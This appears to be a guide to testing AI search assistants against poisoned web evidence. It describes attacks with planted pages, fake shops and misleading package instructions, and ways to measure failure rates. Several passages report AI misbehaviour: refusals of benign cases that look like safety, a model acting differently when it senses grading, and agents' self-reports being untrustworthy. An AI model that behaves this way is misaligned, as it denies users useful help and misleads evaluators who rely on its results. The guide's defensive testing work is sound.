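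Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, counted an answer as a failure only if it presented the fake brand favorably, including weak endorsements such as "worth considering". A cautionary prompt lowered the failure rate in 28 of 30 comparisons.

An attack can also influence answers that don't recommend the attacker's product, so counting only recommendations can miss part of its effect. Chen, Ren and colleagues scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved toward the attacker's aim compared with the same model's answer to the same question without planted pages. With their most effective attack, 15 percent of the answers that didn't recommend the product had moved by at least 0.3.

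### Choosing the questions

A test needs two sets of questions, with results reported separately. Ordinary questions show how often users are likely to meet a problem, and are best sampled at random from real user questions, with personal details removed. High-risk questions show where the product is weak. They should cover login pages, installations, regional shops, brands that have closed, recently popular software projects, and requests that already contain a wrong package name.

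Little-known brands and packages belong in both sets. Luo and Chen found that models recommended a fake brand in 22.8 percent of tests about phones and computers, but in 81.7 percent of tests about restaurants. Models did worst in categories where they disagreed about which real brands to recommend. Testers can probably find hard questions with little effort by asking several models for recommendations without search and choosing topics on which their answers differ.

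A test needs more than one package or brand to represent a category. Bagmar and Saraf used 40 package names, some popular and some obscure, to test whether agents recognized misleading names in general or only the famous ones.

Each question with a planted item also needs a version without it, because an assistant might give a bad answer anyway. *SafeGEO* (2026), a test of shopping recommendations, removes the seller's manipulated page in one comparison and replaces it with a truthful page from the same seller in another. The second comparison shows how much of the seller's success comes from the manipulation and how much from simply appearing in the results.

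Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, also checked that a model could fail each test. They kept a case only if a small model gave the harmful answer when the planted page was present and didn't give it when the page was absent. This removes planted pages that wouldn't mislead any model, but it also raises the failure rate, because every remaining case has already misled one. Evaluators can use this filter for high-risk questions, but shouldn't for the ordinary set.

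### Building a sealed test web

Customers might find fake shops on the real web, so an evaluator has to put them in a sealed test web instead. The test web contains saved copies of real pages, the planted pages, and a search engine that covers only this collection. Bi and colleagues built one from 72,039 real pages and added 770 pages promoting fake brands.

The test's search engine has to handle queries the evaluator didn't plan. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a sealed test with fictional products. The researchers had written the facts, so they knew the right answer. In one run, the model Kimi-K3 read a planted page that mentioned a made-up performance measure. It then searched for that measure, found the attacker's laboratory report, and ranked the attacker's product first, although the product led on none of the four ordinary criteria. A test that gave the model a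 single fixed list of pages would have missed this attack.

Search results in the test should also look the way they do in the product, including any short extracts from the pages. According to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models with search often answer from such extracts without opening the pages.

The planted items only need to record what happened:

- A fake login page can note that the agent submitted the form, and discard the contents.
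- A stand-in for a malicious package can sit in a private registry and leave a mark when its code runs.
- A stand-in for a harmful command can do the same on a disposable machine.
- A fake shop can accept a test card that has no money behind it.

The accounts and passwords on the machine should be invented as well, in case an agent sends them somewhere unexpected.

The address of a planted item can change the result. In Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the untrusted package source every time when it was at an outside address, but missed it in all 10 runs when it was on the same computer. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that a local address looks like an ordinary development server. A planted site should therefore have a realistic address that the test network directs to the evaluator's server. Domains that the evaluator owns are safest, because nobody else can register one if it appears in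 a published log.

Every trial should start from the same saved state, or a note that the assistant saves in one trial may affect the next. Memory therefore needs a separate test, in which the assistant reads a page written to plant a preference in its memory, and a user asks for a related recommendation in later sessions without mentioning the page.

Outsiders usually can't run a sealed test on a commercial assistant. Dong and colleagues left out commercial assistants because they had no way to replace the search tool. An outsider can still test one on the live web, as Netcraft and Podqi did, but can't control which pages it retrieves. The company that makes the assistant can run both kinds of test.

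### Running the trials and checking the outcomes

Assistants don't always give the same answer twice, so testers need to repeat each question. Dong and colleagues ran each case three times, and Bagmar and Saraf ran most of theirs ten times. Repeating a question can reveal intermittent failures, but ten runs are too few to measure their rate precisely. If an agent catches an attack in 6 of 10 runs, its true detection rate could be between 31 and 83 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

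The evaluator should save the full record of each trial, including searches, opened pages, commands and changes to memory. Without this record, an assistant that never saw the planted page looks the same as one that saw it and rejected it. Bi and colleagues couldn't measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol changed its mind after first accepting a fake brand, because the records they received contained only its tool calls and final answers.

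An agent's own account isn't enough to show what it did. Bagmar and Saraf checked which packages were on the machine after each run and where they came from. They used a language model as a judge only when that evidence conflicted with the transcript, and a person confirmed its decision.

Recommendations in text are harder to score, and most researchers use a language model as the judge. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the answer. When Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers after a successful attack, their average rating was 0.61 out of 1, while a separate judge's was 0.30. People should also score a sample to check the judge. Dong and colleagues found over 95 percent agreement between their judge and human reviewers.

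### What published tests have found

These tests all plant misleading material, but they differ in what they plant and what they count:

| Test | What the researchers planted | What they tested | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | One unreliable page alongside five real results | 17 models in three search setups | 4.6–90.5% |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues | Between one and three manipulated results among ten | 13 models | 0.0–31.4% |
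| Luo and Chen | A fake brand name in the top three of ten pages | 12 models | 13.3–73.8% |
| Bi and colleagues | 770 pages promoting fake brands | 10 models | 26.6–69.4% with the standard prompt |
| Bagmar and Saraf | Misleading setup instructions | Nine combinations of agent and model | 0–100%, by attack |

Dong and colleagues' 300 cases cover five risks: hidden instructions, harmful advice, advertising, bias and misinformation. The highest failure rate came from GPT-4.1-mini when it had to answer from one set of search results. The same model failed in 77.8 percent of cases when it could choose its own searches, and in 57.4 percent inside a deep research program. Much of the improvement seems to come from searching more. Without the deep research program, the model's failure rate fell from 74 to 37 percent when the researchers made it use all nine of its allowed searches.

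Model rankings can reverse from one test to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest of the 13 models in Chen, Ren and colleagues' test, with no failures, but failed in 49.8 percent of Luo and Chen's cases. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst in the first test and the best in the second.

Differences in design probably explain much of this. Luo and Chen replaced a real brand's name with a fake one but kept the page's original address, so the fake brand could appear on a reputable site. They also required the models to answer from the pages provided. Chen, Ren and colleagues planted separate pages and let the models search again. Language is a less likely explanation. Luo and Chen's main test was in Chinese, but when they repeated part of it in English, eight of the 12 models stayed within 10 points of their earlier rates.

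Tests have also produced conflicting results on reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before answering. Luo and Chen found that switching it on raised the failure rates of two models by 9 and 18 points, while Bi and colleagues found that it lowered the rates of two other models by between 9 and 20 points. An evaluator should therefore test the settings that customers will use, since a setting that helped one product may not help another.

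Bi and colleagues presented the same false claim as a bare assertion, inside an ordinary guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. With a cautionary prompt, agents that saw the fake brand endorsed it in 28.6, 36.3 and 38.6 percent of trials respectively. The prompt raised the share of trials in which agents found independent evidence about the brand from about 2 to 17 percent, so in most trials they still found none. It also increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter and made all ten models' answers slightly less useful.

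In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents recognized obvious misspellings of package names almost every time, but most combinations of agent and model accepted untrusted package sources. Every combination installed versions with known security flaws in every run. A product that passes a test for misspelled package names may still be unsafe for installing packages.

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards concentrate on hidden instructions. The agent safety chapter of one 2026 card covers attacks by outside testers, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browsing, but has no heading for false pages that contain no instructions. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports large improvements in resisting hidden instructions in coding, computer use and browsing. The card for Mythos 5.1 calls it Anthropic's most robust model so far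 on an outside test of the same problem. These results are useful, but a good score on hidden instructions doesn't show that an assistant will reject a fake shop. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that false evidence misled models far more often than hidden instructions did.

### Measuring the results

Four measures cover most of what an evaluator needs:

- Unsafe recommendation rate = answers that recommend an unsafe item ÷ all answers in trials with a planted item
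- Warning rate = answers that warn about the unsafe item ÷ answers that name it
- False alarm rate = safe items that the assistant rejects or warns against ÷ all safe items tested
- Unsafe action rate = trials in which the agent uses the unsafe item ÷ all trials in which it could

Suppose an assistant goes through 400 trials with a planted item. It leaves the item out of 340 answers, advises against it in 24, recommends it with a warning in 12, and recommends it without a warning in 24. It therefore recommends the item in 36 of the 400 trials, an unsafe recommendation rate of 9 percent. It warns about the item or advises against it in 36 of the 60 answers that mention it, a warning rate of 60 percent. In another 400 trials, each with one safe item, the assistant wrongly warns against or rejects the item in 28, a false alarm rate of 7 percent.

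The false alarm rate is the share of genuine recommendations that a defence removes. Luo and Chen tried a filter that allowed a brand only if it appeared in at least four of the ten pages. The filter removed the fake brand in 90 percent of cases, but on average it also removed 63 percent of the genuine recommendations.

Some researchers calculate the failure rate only from trials in which the agent saw the planted item. That is a good measure of resistance, but the rate across all questions will be lower:

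share of all questions that go wrong = chance of seeing an unsafe item × chance of recommending it once seen

If users' questions lead the assistant to an unsafe item 2 percent of the time, and it recommends 30 percent of the unsafe items it sees, 0.6 percent of its answers are unsafe. The sealed test can estimate the 30 percent, but the 2 percent has to be measured on the live web.

A **calibration score** shows whether the assistant's confidence matches its results. Some assistants can give a probability that a recommendation is right. For others, the evaluator can assign one to each kind of wording before the test. This table uses invented results for 200 recommendations:

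| How the assistant presented the item | Confidence | Recommendations | Right and safe | Actual rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready to use | 99% | 100 | 94 | 94% | 5 points |
| With a specific warning | 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| As a possibility to check | 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |

The score is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each row: (100 × 5 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 15) ÷ 200 = 7 points. A lower score is better. The third row adds the most to the score, but the first is the most dangerous, because six of the recommendations that looked ready to use were wrong or unsafe, compared with the one expected from the stated confidence.

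An assistant can also have a good calibration score and still be useless. In this example, 165 of the 200 recommendations were right, so an assistant that gave every recommendation 82.5 percent confidence would have a perfect calibration score without telling the user which ones to avoid. The evaluator should report calibration alongside the unsafe recommendation rate.

### How many trials are enough

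A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

For 300 trials, the result is about 1 percent. If an assistant answers a million comparable questions a day, that could still mean 10,000 failures a day.

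| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per million questions at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 129 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row matches a real result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could still be 2.3 percent. In a different test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts.

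An evaluator would need about 7,500 independent trials without a failure to show that install commands meet the 0.04 percent limit in the earlier example. Few teams can run that many realistic installations, which is another reason to use controls that don't depend on the model's judgment, such as a private mirror.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. If *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is how strongly the outcomes of the same question agree, from 0 to 1, then:

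effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 100 questions are each asked three times and the correlation between repeats (*r*) is 0.8, the 300 trials provide only about as much information as 115 independent trials. Bagmar and Saraf's results suggest that agreement between repeats can be high, since all ten runs had the same outcome in 56 of 72 sets of ten identical runs.

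The same problem affects Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested it on 264 attacks, which would rule out a failure rate above 1.1 percent if the attacks were independent. But they used only 44 questions, each with six kinds of planted material. If the outcome depended entirely on the question, the limit would be 6.6 percent. The right limit is probably between the two, and it applies only to attacks like theirs.

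### How a test can mislead

**Refusals can look like safety.** An assistant that never recommends anything has an unsafe recommendation rate of zero. In Chen, Ren and colleagues' test of skill files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted no fabricated skills, but it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases that contained no attack. Djire and colleagues average the rate of invented packages over prompts. An answer with no packages gets the best possible result on that measure, but the worst possible result on their separate utility score. Evaluators should report how many answers were useful as well as how many were safe.

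An answer's correctness has to be checked separately from how helpful it looks to a judge. When models could choose their own searches, Dong and colleagues' helpfulness score was slightly higher with the planted page (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4), so a misleading answer can evidently look just as helpful as a good one.

**Old registry data produces false failures.** Churilov's corrections, made partly for out-of-date package lists, lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth. The evaluator should look up each name when the assistant answers, save the registry's response with a timestamp, and repeat any lookup that fails.

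**The answer may come from a different model than the one being tested.** *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's safety filters flagged independent testers' prompts in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who used Anthropic's developer interface got a refusal. Evaluators testing the whole product should count the substitute's answer because customers would receive it too, but if they don't check the logs, they will attribute the result to the wrong model.

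**The model may recognize the test.** *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Digital Applied, says that Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 behaving differently when it senses that it is being graded. The post is about coding, and it is unclear how much this affects recommendations. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using real users' wording, realistic addresses and mostly harmless pages. They can also compare the sealed test with a sample of answers from normal use. If the assistant searches more or gives more warnings in the test, its score is probably too good.

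A change to the model, the search service, the system prompt or a tool is a reason to repeat the test, because it can alter the results. Live results can change even faster, as Podqi found between its two September rounds. The evaluator should keep one fixed set of questions for comparing versions and a second, private set that changes regularly, because companies may train later models on published questions. Planted pages also need new dates, since an agent could reasonably ignore an old page when newer ones disagree. Dong and colleagues therefore regenerate each page with the date of the test.

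### Handling the harmful names

A large test will probably uncover names and sites that an attacker could use, or already does. Before starting, the evaluator should decide who will receive each kind of finding:

| Finding | Who needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| An invented package name that nobody has registered | The registry, which can block the name |
| A registered package that appears malicious | The registry and a malware database such as OSV |
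| A live fake shop or login page | The site's host, the domain's registrar, the imitated brand and blocklists |
| A page or skill file with hidden instructions | The platform that hosts it |
| The question that led to any of these | The assistant's maker |

Testers may want to check in advance that these organizations accept reports. When Churilov tried to report invented npm names, npm's security mailbox no longer took outside reports, and its support site directed him to a bug-bounty program that didn't suit academic research. He sent the names to Socket instead.

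The evaluator shouldn't register the names unless the registry agrees. A harmless placeholder keeps attackers out only while someone controls the account. Churilov registered none of the names he found.

Researchers can publish the rates, the method and the kinds of mistakes without publishing the names. Churilov's current paper prints only invented names that outsiders can't register, and he offers the models' raw answers to verified researchers on request. Chen, Ren and colleagues publish their code, questions and cleaned-up answers, but share the planted pages only with people who agree not to use them on the live web. Luo and Chen keep their altered pages private. Restricting access makes the results harder to check, so independent researchers need a practical way to apply for the data.

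The raw logs need the same protection as the list of names, because the assistant's answers contain the same names. Keeping these files outside any folder the team plans to publish and searching every release for the names beforehand would both make an accidental upload like Churilov's less likely.
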